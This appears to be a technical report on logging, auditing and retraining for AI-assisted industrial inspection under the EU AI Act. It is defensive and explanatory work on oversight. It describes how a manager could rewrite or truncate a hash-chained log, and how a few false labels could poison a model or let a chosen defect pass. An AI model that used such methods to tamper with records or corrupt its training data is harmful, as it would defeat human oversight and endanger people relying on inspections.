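The EU AI Act regulates the AI system, while ISO/IEC 17020 regulates the inspection. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The German engineering association VDE writes in *EU AI Act* (2025) that these logs should help to detect risks and significant modifications, let the provider follow the system's performance after sale, and let the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, monitor its operation. These purposes do not include helping a fabricator contest a rejected weld.

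Article 12 prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification systems. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished company compliance page, mistakenly presents these as minimum requirements for high-risk systems generally. The mistake matters here because a high-risk inspection system could probably comply with Article 12 without recording who overruled it.

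Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers. Whether the provider or the deployer holds the logs depends on where the software runs. If it runs on the provider's servers, an inspection body may have no logs to consult when an appeal arrives, unless its contract gives it access.

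### Two unfinished standards

Two standards are meant to turn Article 12 into engineering requirements. The international one is ISO/IEC 24970, the draft described above. In early June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that it had reached the final-draft stage. The German standards institute, DIN, refers to it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page for the German version, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). That version was still based on a final draft.

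The European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international text and is further from completion. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists 28 May 2026 as the date the draft went out for comment and 30 May 2027 as the expected publication date. Publication then would leave six months before the logging duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems in December 2027. If the European Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the parts of the law it covers.

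CEN's draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from automatic logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must let a provider or authority verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition without showing whether the inspector was right about the bubble. Human oversight has a separate draft standard, prEN 18229-3, and comments on it closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

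Where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, CEN's draft would require logs to be kept until people can identify the harm and attribute it. For a camera that inspects pressure vessels, this could mean decades, compared with the Act's minimum of six months. The draft's wording may change before publication.

### How a hash chain reveals tampering

A log that people can edit without being detected is weak evidence, particularly when the inspection body that keeps it is under investigation. ISO/IEC 17020 requires safeguards against tampering and loss, and a hash chain is a common one.

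A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short string of fixed length, called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second file that has the same digest. In a hash chain, each log entry stores a digest computed from its own record and the previous entry's digest:

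h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i)).

Here H is the hash function, record(i) is the i-th record and h(i) is its digest. The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous digest.

Suppose entry 212 records the disputed vial with the reason "line backed up, released". After a complaint, a manager changes the reason to "swirled, speck rose". An auditor who recalculates the digest from the altered record gets a value that differs from the stored h(212). The manager could replace h(212) as well, but the log software calculated h(213) from the old value, so the mismatch would then appear at entry 213. Deleting or inserting an entry in the middle of the log also causes a mismatch.

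A manager who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating every digest from entry 212 onwards, which takes an ordinary computer less than a second and produces a consistent chain. Deleting entries from the end is even easier. If someone deletes the last 25 of 585 entries, the remaining 560 still form a valid chain, with nothing to show that it was once longer.

The remedy for both problems is to give a copy of the latest digest to someone outside the manager's control. The inspection body could send it to the client or another outside party every evening. A typical digest is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing useful about the records. If the outsider holds h(585), a shortened or rewritten log can no longer produce the matching value. With daily copies, up to a day's entries, those made since the last copy, can still be changed undetected.

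An outside copy doesn't help if an entry was false from the start. An inspector who never touched the vial can type "swirled, speck rose" at 10:10, and the chain will preserve the false entry. The chain also can't show that someone failed to make an entry. A signature or password helps to establish who wrote an entry, but checking whether it is true takes other evidence, such as a video of the workstation or a second examination of the vial.

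Hash chains suit the duty to keep original and amended records. To amend entry 212, for example, the inspector leaves it unchanged and adds a new entry that refers to it. Manufacturers could also use digests to detect unauthorised changes to a tested model, as PIC/S wants them to do, by comparing the model file's digest with the one they recorded at approval.

### What an 85% override rate means

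Once a log covers both overrides and acceptances, managers will want to summarize it with the override rate, the share of AI flags that people overrule. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean that the AI is bad or the inspectors are stubborn. In the worked example, 495 of the 585 flags are false, so a perfect inspector overrules 85% of the flags even though the AI performs exactly as specified.

The table below compares that rate with four others, each for a batch of 10,000 items. In every row except the second, inspectors see only the flagged items and judge them all correctly.

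| Situation | Flags | Overruled | Override rate | Defective items released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as specified | 585 | 495 | 85% | 10 |
| Same AI, inspector overrules the same number at random | 585 | 495 | 85% | 86 |
| Same AI, half as many defects in the batch | 543 | 498 | 92% | 5 |
| AI makes twice as many false calls | 1,080 | 990 | 92% | 10 |
| AI's sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% | 555 | 495 | 89% | 40 |

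The inspector who overrules flags at random has the same override rate as the perfect inspector but releases 76 more defective items. A cleaner batch and a deteriorating model both raise the rate to 92%. The last row is the most worrying because missed defects quadruple while the override rate rises by only about four points, which a manager could mistake for ordinary variation.

A target would make things worse. If a manager decided that 85% was too high and asked for 50%, inspectors would have to reject about 200 sound items to comply.

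### Telling the causes apart

The simplest test of the model is to run a fixed set of stored photographs through it every week. A static model that gives repeatable outputs should return identical results each time, so any difference means someone has changed the software or the threshold. Stored photographs bypass the camera, so they can't reveal a dirty lens. To detect one, the factory needs to run a set of physical reference vials, some with known particles, down the line.

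Planted items of this kind are also the most practical way to notice a fall in sensitivity. If the factory ran 100 vials with known defects past the camera, the model should flag about 90. If it flagged only 60, chance could not plausibly explain the shortfall. Examining 500 randomly chosen passes would be much less informative, because even after sensitivity had fallen to 60%, there would be a 12% chance of finding no misses among them. The planted defects have to resemble real ones, and someone has to make sure that all the planted vials are taken off the line.

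An inspection body can find inspector error by re-examining a random sample of dismissed flags. Of the 495 flags that the random inspector above overruled, 76 concern real defects, so a sample of 50 would contain about eight, while the perfect inspector's sample would contain none. Carefully examining 50 flags can therefore distinguish the two inspectors, which the override rate could not do. The body should also sample accepted flags, because sampling only dismissed ones would catch only inspectors who dismiss too much.

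Planted items can test people too. Airport X-ray systems insert images of fake weapons into scans of real bags and record whether the screener responds. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to ensure a reviewer's input is meaningful. On a vial line, this could mean showing the inspector a vial with a known defect, labelled "pass".

Comparing inspectors' override rates helps explain them if the software assigns flags to inspectors at random. An inspector whose rate differs from everyone else's is probably the reason for the difference, but if all the rates rise together, the model, the camera or the batch has probably changed.

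Drift is a gradual change in items or conditions away from those the model was tested on. Tracking both the share of items the AI flags and the override rate helps to detect it. When false calls double, flags and the override rate both rise. When a supplier sends a batch full of defects, flags also rise, but a perfect inspector overrules a smaller share of them. Simple image measurements, such as average brightness, can then help to identify a cause. The body should calculate all of these separately for each site, camera and product, because a company-wide average can hide a fault at one site.

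Several things may change in the same week, and tired inspectors may respond badly to a surge of false calls. The measures narrow down where to look, but someone still has to inspect the lens.

### What irritated comments can uncover

The reasons people type when they override an output can reveal faults that a count of overrides would miss. An early example comes from medicine, where hospital record systems use rules to generate alerts, for instance about an overdue test, and clinicians can override an alert and type a comment. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) examined the rules that had attracted at least ten such comments in one health system. They read samples of the comments and judged that 62 rules were broken, 13 could be improved and 45 worked properly.

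They then tested three automatic ways of ranking the rules to see which would put the broken ones at the top. Ranking by the number of comments did slightly worse than chance, with only eight broken rules in the top 20. Searching for words typical of annoyed comments put 16 in the top 20, almost as many as the 17 found by a simple statistical classifier trained on the comments.

The researchers found faults affecting 26% of the system's active rules, which they described as a lower bound. The test is somewhat circular, because they used the comments both to decide which rules were broken and to rank them. They also could not find broken rules that nobody complained about. Their alerts came from hand-written rules, where a comment such as "patient is already on this drug" can lead a programmer to the faulty line. A comment on an image model's error rarely points to anything so specific, though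 maintenance staff could still use a cluster of angry notes about camera 3 to decide where to start.

Later work in medicine has used people's responses as well as their words. In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) trained models on nearly three million alerts at an American medical centre to predict how users would respond. They then examined which circumstances drove the predictions, which led to 96 helpful suggestions for changing the alerts. These changes could have eliminated about 9% of the alerts. The method needs records of both acceptances and overrides, because a model trained only on overrides can't learn what distinguishes the two.

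There seems to be no published equivalent for inspection AI. Trying one would be inexpensive, since a factory with the log described above already has the comments and could check a sample of suspected faults against physical tests. Using physical tests would also avoid the circularity in the hospital study. Inspectors would probably stop writing useful comments if nobody acted on them.

### Blame after a missed defect

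A log that helps engineers find faults can also help lawyers establish who is to blame. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested how an AI's disagreement affects blame in medicine. They asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and varied what the AI had done.

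| Share of mock jurors siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and jurors knew its false-alarm rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors were considerably more likely to blame the radiologist for leaving the abnormality out of the report when the AI had flagged it. Agreeing with the AI did not clearly protect the radiologist, since the small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. Telling jurors how often the AI's flags were wrong cancelled the extra blame in the brain bleed case, but in the cancer case the reduction was small enough to be due to chance.

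The participants read short descriptions online, with no lawyers, expert witnesses or deliberation. A company's internal inquiry into a failed weld would also differ from an American malpractice trial. Even so, the extra blame for overruling a flag gives inspectors a reason to accept wrong flags.

If an inspector responded by accepting every flag in the worked example, they would reject 495 sound items, and the log would show perfect agreement between the inspector and the AI. Managers might take that as evidence that the AI is reliable. Re-examining accepted flags at random would expose the problem, which is another reason to include them in the sample.

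The brain-bleed result suggests a partial remedy. Each record could include the model's measured false-call rate for that type of item at the time. If an investigator reviewing an override could see that 85% of such flags are wrong, they would have less reason to conclude that overriding this one was unreasonable.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure over which they had little control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators who misread the situation.

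The choice of fields in an inspection log can make the inspector a crumple zone, the person who takes the blame for problems others helped cause. The record above identifies people by name and the model by version number. Suppose a supervisor gives one inspector two hours to go through all 585 flags, or about 12 seconds each, and the inspector releases a defective vial. The log would show a hasty decision by inspector 12, but not the supervisor's schedule or the engineer who set a threshold that generates so many false calls. Adding the length of the queue, the time allotted and the names of whoever approved the threshold and the schedule would take little effort, because these change at most once a shift. However, a manager who chooses the fields has an obvious reason to leave out details that could implicate management.

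### Being watched

Detailed logs are also a form of workplace surveillance. Timestamps show how fast an inspector works and when breaks begin, and the logs also show how often the inspector disagrees with the AI. According to NATA's summary of ISO/IEC 17020, inspection bodies must monitor their inspectors and consider the results when deciding whether to keep them authorised, so a log entry can affect an inspector's livelihood.

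Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved workers' performance, and some evidence that it increased stress. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers from many kinds of jobs. Workers had better attitudes where the monitoring was open and less invasive. These findings are not specific to people who review AI outputs. In that work, there is an added risk that an inspector who knows the team's average override rate will drift towards it, regardless of the items being reviewed.

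Replacing names with codes in routine reports would reduce the pressure. Engineers looking for a faulty camera don't need to know who inspector 12 is. But in a team of three, everyone will know anyway, and the inspection body sometimes needs the name. The ICO expects organisations to be able to review or overturn earlier decisions if, for example, one reviewer has gone rogue, which requires linking the decisions to that person. A workable compromise is to keep the list of names separately, require a stated reason to open it, and log each time someone does.

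Inspection bodies can also judge inspectors on re-examined items rather than on override rates and speed, though this takes more work than reading a number off a dashboard. The ICO adds that reviewers need a manageable caseload. If inspectors can see their own records in the log, they can use them to show that 12 seconds per vial was not enough time.

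## Turning corrections into training data

To improve the camera that inspects vials, its supplier needs photographs with labels, the answers a model learns from. The log seems to contain them already, with no extra work needed. An inspector changed "particle" to "air bubble" on vial 20417, so the photograph could go straight into the next training set, labelled as a sound vial.

But an override is a judgement, and nobody knew whether this one was right until the laboratory checked the vial nine days later. Inspectors also make some overrides without judging whether the AI output was right. A weld that passes with permitted pores still has pores, so a model trained on it as "no defect" would learn to ignore them.

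### What a label is worth

The table ranks four kinds of label from the weakest evidence to the strongest, with rough costs and delays.

| Source of the label | Cost | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector's correction | Up to a minute of work | None | Includes that person's mistakes |
| Agreement of several inspectors | Several minutes of work | Hours or days | All of them may make the same mistake |
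| Laboratory or destructive test | Specialist time, and sometimes the item itself | Days or weeks | Too expensive for most items |
| Later failure traced to a flaw | Repairs, a recall or an injury | Months to decades | Covers only items that fail |

A later failure is strong evidence that an item was defective, but a cracked weld may hold for years, so the absence of failure is only weak evidence that an item was sound. Oppermann and colleagues noted that quality problems often emerge late in production or after it. By then a model may already have been trained on the wrong label, so someone has to be able to trace the failed item back to its photograph.

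In draft Annex 22, PIC/S asks for "a very high degree of correctness" in the labels used to test a model. It suggests having several experts verify the labels independently, or using validated equipment or laboratory tests. The draft sets no such standard for training labels, so a manufacturer could train on raw overrides and save the expensive labels for testing. That may work if the errors in the overrides are random, since a model can often learn despite some of them, but it works much less well if the errors are all in the same direction.

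Agreement among several inspectors doesn't necessarily remove such a bias. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed a medical task in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. When 25% were cancerous, voting reduced the misses.

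Majority voting makes the more likely answer even more likely, including when that answer is wrong. If each inspector independently has a 60% chance of missing a faint crack, a majority of three will miss it 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71% of the time. Trained inspectors should do better than students, but defects in the worked example are ten times rarer than the cancerous cells were.

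Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a commercial labelling platform, where workers received feedback on some images with known answers. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of those feedback images were cancerous than when only 20% were, even though the share of cancerous images in the real work stayed at 20%. Asking workers for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. An inspection body could copy both measures cheaply.

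### The misses that nobody labels

Suppose inspectors review all 585 flags in the worked example without a mistake, and nobody examines the 9,415 passed items. The only defects on record are then the 90 that the AI flagged, so it appears to catch every defect when it actually catches 90 out of 100. This is called the selective labels problem, and reviewing the flags more carefully doesn't solve it.

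The training data also become lopsided, because the 495 false calls return as corrections that train the next model to flag less, and no corrections train it to flag more. If the supplier labels every passed item "sound" for convenience, the ten missed defects also enter the training set as examples of good products.

Inspectors can estimate the number of misses by examining a random sample of passed items. A 20% sample is 1,883 items, or nearly 16 hours of work at 30 seconds each, and on average it contains two of the ten misses. Each sampled item represents five passed items, so two misses in the sample give an estimate of 2 × 5 = 10 misses overall and a detection rate of 90 ÷ (90 + 10) = 90%.

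That is the average result, and a single audit can be some way off:

| Misses found in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 95% |
| 2 | 30% | 90% |
| 3 | 20% | 86% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 82% or lower |

So after 16 hours of flawless work, the auditors still have a one-in-nine chance of concluding that the AI misses nothing. If they examine n passed items, the chance that all ten misses escape them is roughly

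(1 − n ÷ 9,415)^10.

This falls to 5% when n is about 2,400. A 95% chance of finding even one miss therefore takes about 20 hours.

Auditors can do better by concentrating on the passed items with the highest defect scores, which are the model's least certain passes. Suppose seven of the ten misses are among the 1,000 highest-scoring passes. Checking half of those and 5% of the other 8,415 means 921 examinations, which take under eight hours and have a 99% chance of finding at least one miss. To estimate the total number of misses, the auditors count each one found among the high scorers as two and each one found among the rest as 20. A single chance find among the rest can therefore distort the estimate, and the method loses its advantage if most of the misses have low defect scores.

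All these figures assume that auditors recognise every defect they see. With about one defect in every 940 passed items, they will overlook some. If they overlooked half the defects in the 20% sample, the estimate from it would be five misses and a detection rate of 95%.

Projects that clean up old labels can also miss errors in the labels nobody reviews. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of a language task, a panel of models picked out the most doubtful of 4,917 labelled items, and people reviewed only those. This saved a lot of work, but the paper acknowledges that errors among the other labels remain a separate sampling question.

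When an AI decides where to inspect, gaps in its training data can widen by themselves. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier mathematical model of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues, in which a city sends police to each area in proportion to the crimes discovered there. In the model, even if two areas differ only slightly, the one with more crime eventually gets all the police. A restaurant ranking that learns only from violations inspectors found could drift in the same way, because a kitchen that nobody visits never has a violation recorded.

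### When the AI's mistakes return as labels

Flagged items also get wrong labels, because automation bias leads inspectors to accept some false calls. These labels are anchored, meaning that the person who set them had seen the AI output and moved towards it. If inspectors accepted one in ten of the 495 false calls, about 50 sound items would enter the training data as defective, alongside 90 real defects. Over a third of the "defective" labels would be wrong, and the next model would learn the old model's mistakes from them.

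*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured anchoring with 410 online workers, who tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Some worked alone and others saw tags suggested by GPT-4. The researchers treated the majority view of five workers as the correct answer for each excerpt and scored GPT-4 against it. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same in both cases.

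Some suggestions may have been right and improved the labels, so bias may not explain the whole rise. Choosing themes is also more subjective than looking for a crack, and these workers were not experts. But a firm that had only the assisted labels would report 0.79 and could not tell how much of that figure reflected the model's performance rather than its influence on the labels.

Anchoring also makes agreement less informative. When workers saw no suggestions, all five chose only 8% of the tags that GPT-4 had proposed. When the screen highlighted those tags, all five chose 38%. Agreement among five inspectors who have all seen the same box around a speck is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five who haven't.

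More factual work is also affected. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI had entered for tables of emissions data. They showed a weak tendency to underreport errors, which saved them work. People who liked AI less were more accurate because they left fewer of its errors uncorrected, so the quality of the labels depended partly on who did the checking.

Frequent edits don't prove that an inspector is judging independently of the AI. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) tracked how people revised an AI's division of videos into segments. They accepted only 24.2% of the segments unchanged and moved the boundaries of 64.7%, but deleted none. Similarly, an inspector may adjust every box the AI draws without checking whether it contains a defect.

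### Simulations of repeated retraining

The best-known simulations of repeated retraining come from medicine. In 2020, Adam and colleagues based theirs on records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays and a model that predicted which patients would die. They worried that doctors who believed a wrong prediction of death might switch a patient to palliative care, and that the patient would then die, making the prediction look correct in the records.

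Their rule for producing the next round of labels is simple. A patient who would have died anyway gets the label "died". A patient who would have survived also gets that label if the model wrongly predicted death and the doctor followed the prediction. If the model raises false alarms for a share γ of survivors and doctors follow a share p of those alarms, the share of survivors with a wrong label is

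γ × p.

In the worked example, γ is 5% and p is 10%, so 0.5% of the 9,900 sound items, about 50, get a wrong label.

The simulated model started with a false-alarm rate of 20%. After each round, the researchers retrained it on the corrupted labels and reset its threshold so that the rate still appeared to be 20% on the data collected so far. On clean test data, the true false-alarm rate kept climbing when doctors followed every prediction, and climbed more slowly when they followed fewer. In one comparison, a model not updated since 1997 did better than one retrained every year on corrupted labels, but one retrained every year on clean labels did best.

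AUC, a common summary score, did not show the damage. It is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it depends only on how the model ranks cases. That ranking barely changed as the threshold got worse. An inspection body that tracked only AUC could therefore see a steady figure while false calls multiplied.

The follow-up by Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, added data on income and credit risk. It compared two ways of halving the number of wrong labels: having people correct a random half of the model's errors, and using a stricter threshold. Correction by people did less lasting harm to the model because it also removed some of the model's confident errors. However, real inspectors tend to catch obvious errors and leave plausible ones, so their corrections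 aren't random.

Adam and colleagues also tested software that searches for mislabelled examples. In the income data, it found random errors fairly well but was worse at finding errors that came from the model. In the credit data, it did no better than chance at finding the model's errors. This makes sense because a label that copies a model's mistake fits the patterns the model has learned, so it doesn't look out of place.

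These simulations mostly assumed the worst case, in which people follow every wrong prediction. In inspection, a later test can also still correct a wrong label, because a sound weld stays sound whatever the inspector writes, whereas a wrong prediction in intensive care can change what happens to the patient. But the worst case is realistic for misses. If nobody looks at passed items and the supplier labels them all "sound", every miss becomes a wrong label.

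More recent work has moved from records to language models. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) trained a small model on reviews of scientific papers from one conference's earlier years. It then trained a successor on varying mixes of that model's reviews and the next year's official ones. The paper's subtitle calls the problem "scientific-judgment collapse". Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test in a factory, with real inspectors' anchored labels and several generations of model.

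### How much harm one wrong label can do

A single bad label among 10,000 may hardly matter, but some systems learn from very few labels. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) describes a detector that stores small patches of photographs of good products. It flags a new photograph if any part looks too different from the stored patches. When an engineer marks a flagged photograph as normal, the system can add up to 784 of its patches to the store, and the change takes effect immediately.

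Corrections significantly improved detection in 12 of 15 product categories when the detector started with only ten photographs of good products. They closed a median of 66% of the gap to a detector built from the full set of training photographs. A typical review would take about a minute.

The simulated engineer was always right, though. The detector built from ten photographs held only 78 patches, so one defective product marked "normal" could add ten times that many, some of them showing the defect. In a mature store of nearly 12,000 patches, those additions would make up less than 7%. The method is therefore most vulnerable to a wrong label on a new production line, where it is also most useful. A medicines manufacturer could not use it this way in critical applications under draft Annex 22, which allows only static models there.

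Abbas and colleagues found that testing the detector on the photographs the engineer had corrected was also misleading. Its AUC rose towards 1.0 because it was comparing those photographs with copies of themselves. On photographs of metal grids that nobody had corrected, the basic version's AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.82. Judging a correction programme by the model's performance on corrected items will nearly always make the programme look successful.

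### Combining inspectors who disagree

A simple vote treats all inspectors as equally skilled. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how accurate each person is and what condition each item is in, both at once and without any ground truth. For inspection it would work like this:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer for each item.
2. Use those answers to estimate the share of defective items, and how often each inspector recognises a defective item and a sound one.
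3. Recalculate the probability that each item is defective, giving more weight to the votes of more accurate inspectors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the figures settle.

Suppose inspectors A, B and C each judge the same 1,000 difficult welds without seeing the AI output. The table groups the welds by which inspectors called them defective.

| Who says "defective" | Welds | Majority vote | Probability defective after one round | Probability once settled |
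|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 189 | Defective | 99% | 99% |
| A and either B or C | 172 | Defective | 88% | 92% |
| B and C | 61 | Defective | 61% | 16% |
| A only | 49 | Sound | 33% | 69% |
| B or C only | 248 | Sound | 10% | 3% |
| Nobody | 281 | Sound | 1% | 1% |

A rejects 86% of the welds that the majority rejects, and B and C reject 80% each. A also accepts 92% of the welds that the majority accepts, compared with 79% for B and C. These differences shift the probabilities in A's favour, so A's estimated accuracy rises in the next round. The estimates settle at about 95% accuracy for A and 70% for B and C. The method then overturns the majority on 110 welds, the 61 that only B and C rejected and the 49 that only A rejected. If the estimates are right, about 50 labels are still wrong, compared with about 110 under the majority vote.

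In this example the method's output matches A every time, so it doesn't reflect the combined judgment of three people. The method also assumes that the inspectors make errors independently. If B and C had both copied the AI output, the method would rate them as skilled because they always agreed and count every disagreement as A's error, so the AI output would override the only independent inspector. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) addresses a similar problem with online workers' labels that contain AI answers.

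A laboratory could test a few dozen of the welds to check both the estimates and the assumption. The sample should include some welds on which all three inspectors agreed, because no method of counting votes can detect a mistake that all three made.

Some disagreements arise because none of the available labels clearly fits. A shallow mark may not be clearly a scratch or a crack, and inspectors have to guess if the form offers only those two choices. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) suggests offering in-between labels, which a team can use to collect the hard cases and work on them separately.

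### Corrections with a motive

People sometimes enter a correction because it suits them. Suppose a manufacturer is late with an order, and a manager presses inspectors to clear findings. They dismiss 30 of the 90 real defects as harmless marks, so the records show 60 defects and 525 false calls. If the supplier trains the next model on those records, the model may learn to ignore that kind of defect. On the same records, it would look better than the old model, with the same 60 detections and 30 fewer false calls. The pressure to clear one order would then affect the inspection of every later order, even if no one applied it again.

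Honest challenges can also bias training data towards acceptance, because fabricators appeal against rejections but not passes. A supplier that retrained its model on upheld appeals alone would teach it only to flag less, even if every appeal deserved to succeed.

A supplier whose contract promises a certain accuracy gains by classifying overrides as inspector errors. Inspectors' pay can also distort labels if it includes a bonus for agreeing with the AI, which rewards copying its output, or for finding its errors, which rewards inventing them. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes ways to use monitoring and payment to get better labels from people who work with AI, and cautions that firms using these methods should ensure fair wages and transparent policies.

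Someone who wants to sabotage a model, or get a particular defect past it, may need only a few false labels. If the training data contain only 12 examples of a rare crack, relabelling six as scratches corrupts half the model's evidence about that crack.

Motivated corrections, unlike honest mistakes, often lean towards one result and cluster around particular clients or delivery dates. Suppose an inspector dismisses all 60 flags on one client's goods. If those goods were like the rest of the worked example, about nine of the 60 flags would be real defects, and the chance that none were would be less than one in 10,000. The client may simply make better products, so this doesn't prove dishonesty, but it is a good reason for someone else to re-examine those 60 items.

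### Keeping bad corrections out

The ICO warns that inappropriate actions by human reviewers can corrupt an AI system and introduce new errors. The basic precaution is to decide what happens to an item separately from how to label it for training. The inspector can correct the AI's output and release the vial today, while the label stays out of the training data until someone has checked it or a sample of similar ones.

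Random audits should cover passed items as well as accepted and dismissed flags. Software or an outside party should draw the sample. If a production manager could choose it, or knew in advance which batches it would include, the audit would mostly measure how well people work when they expect a check.

In blind relabelling, another inspector labels an item without seeing the AI output or the earlier correction. In the example above, inspectors accepted about 140 flags, of which 90 were real defects and 50 were false calls. Relabelling them all would take about 70 minutes. If the new inspector recognised 80% of defective items and 98% of sound ones, as the second reader did earlier, they would dispute 49 of the false calls and 18 of the real defects, leaving 67 items for an arbitrator or a laboratory. In practice, the new inspector would probably dispute fewer of the false calls, because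 items that both the AI and an inspector got wrong are harder than average.

A blind label also helps to show how much the AI influences people. In 2022, Adam and colleagues recommended recording a clinician's opinion before the prediction appears and again immediately afterwards. They suggested doing this for a random fraction of patients, to avoid disrupting work, and leaving cases with unreliable predictions out of retraining. In inspection, each label could record whether the inspector had already seen the AI output. The supplier could then give less weight to labels made after the inspector saw it, or exclude those labels.

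*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a working arrangement of this kind for checking AI customer conversations. An AI judge and a person label each sampled conversation independently. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the AI's reasoning, then decides. Top annotators audit a sample of those decisions, and experts can overrule them. The more expensive reviewers spend their time on disputes, so mistakes that the AI and the first person share still get through. An inspection body would therefore also need random audits.

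Separating roles limits how much any one person's motives can affect the training labels. The ICO expects the provider of an AI system and the organisation that uses it to keep separate human review processes. In inspection, this would stop the supplier from being the only judge of which overrides were right. A manufacturer should also keep its sales and production managers out of decisions about labels.

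PIC/S is stricter about test data. Under its draft annex, people who develop or train a model must never have had access to test data split from the same pool as the training data. The manufacturer must log every access to the test data and every change to it, and keep no copies elsewhere. If an organisation is too small to separate these roles, someone who might have seen the test data may work on training only alongside a colleague who has not, which PIC/S calls the four-eyes principle. The same pairing would suit a small inspection body where the inspector who made a correction also prepares the training set.

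Some bad corrections will end up in the training data despite checks. If each label is linked to the person who set it and to every model trained on it, the inspection body can withdraw one inspector's labels and identify the affected models. Without those links, it may have to discard the whole training set or keep using labels it knows it can't trust.

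## Retraining and releasing a corrected model

Suppose the supplier of the vial camera has 600 photographs of air bubbles that the model labelled as particles, and a laboratory has confirmed that every vial was sound. The camera will keep making the same mistake until someone changes the model or its settings.

### Four ways to use a correction

The supplier's options differ in how much of the system they alter. The times below leave out testing and approval.

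| Method | What changes | Time to make the change | What may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | The score an item needs to get a flag | Minutes | Detection of real defects with similar scores |
| Edit stored examples | The reference images that the model compares items with | Minutes | Detection of defects that resemble a wrongly stored example |
| Retrain in batches | Potentially every parameter | Hours or days | Anything, including cases the old version got right |
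| Learn continuously | Parameters, after each correction or each shift | None; it happens during use | Anything, with no fixed version to test |

Moving the threshold is the smallest change, but it doesn't make the model better at telling bubbles from particles. Vial 20417 scored 0.71, so clearing it means raising the threshold from 0.50 to above 0.71. If 15 of the 90 defects the model catches in the worked example score between those figures, misses would rise from 10 to 25. Abbas and colleagues mention earlier research in which people's feedback on flagged items adjusts the threshold, which guarantees a limit on false calls but not on misses.

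Retraining can teach the model the difference. The supplier adds the 600 photographs to the original training data and trains a new version. Training on the new photographs alone would be risky, because a network can lose what it learned from earlier images, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Even when trained on both sets, the new version may get worse at finding cracks, although none of the corrections involved cracks.

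A continuously learning model updates itself while in use. If tired inspectors on a night shift dismissed real particles as bubbles, the model could be more likely to make the same mistake by morning. Test results would also go out of date quickly, because the model would keep changing after it passed.

In *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), the European network ENIQ accepts only frozen software for qualification, the formal proof that a nuclear inspection method performs as required. It suggests that the qualified model could stay in use while a second model learns from new inspection data. Inspectors could not use the second model's results, but the supplier could build the next qualified version from it. ENIQ only sketches this idea and leaves continuous learning outside the scope of its guidance.

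### Correcting a detector by editing its memory

PatchCore, the detector that Abbas and colleagues corrected in their August 2026 study, keeps a "memory bank" of patches from photographs of good products. Because this knowledge is a list of examples, people can edit it without retraining anything. The procedure works like this:

1. The software divides a photograph into 784 patches, and a fixed neural network turns each patch into 1,536 numbers.
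2. It measures each patch's average distance to the nine most similar patches in the bank. The largest of these 784 averages is the photograph's score.
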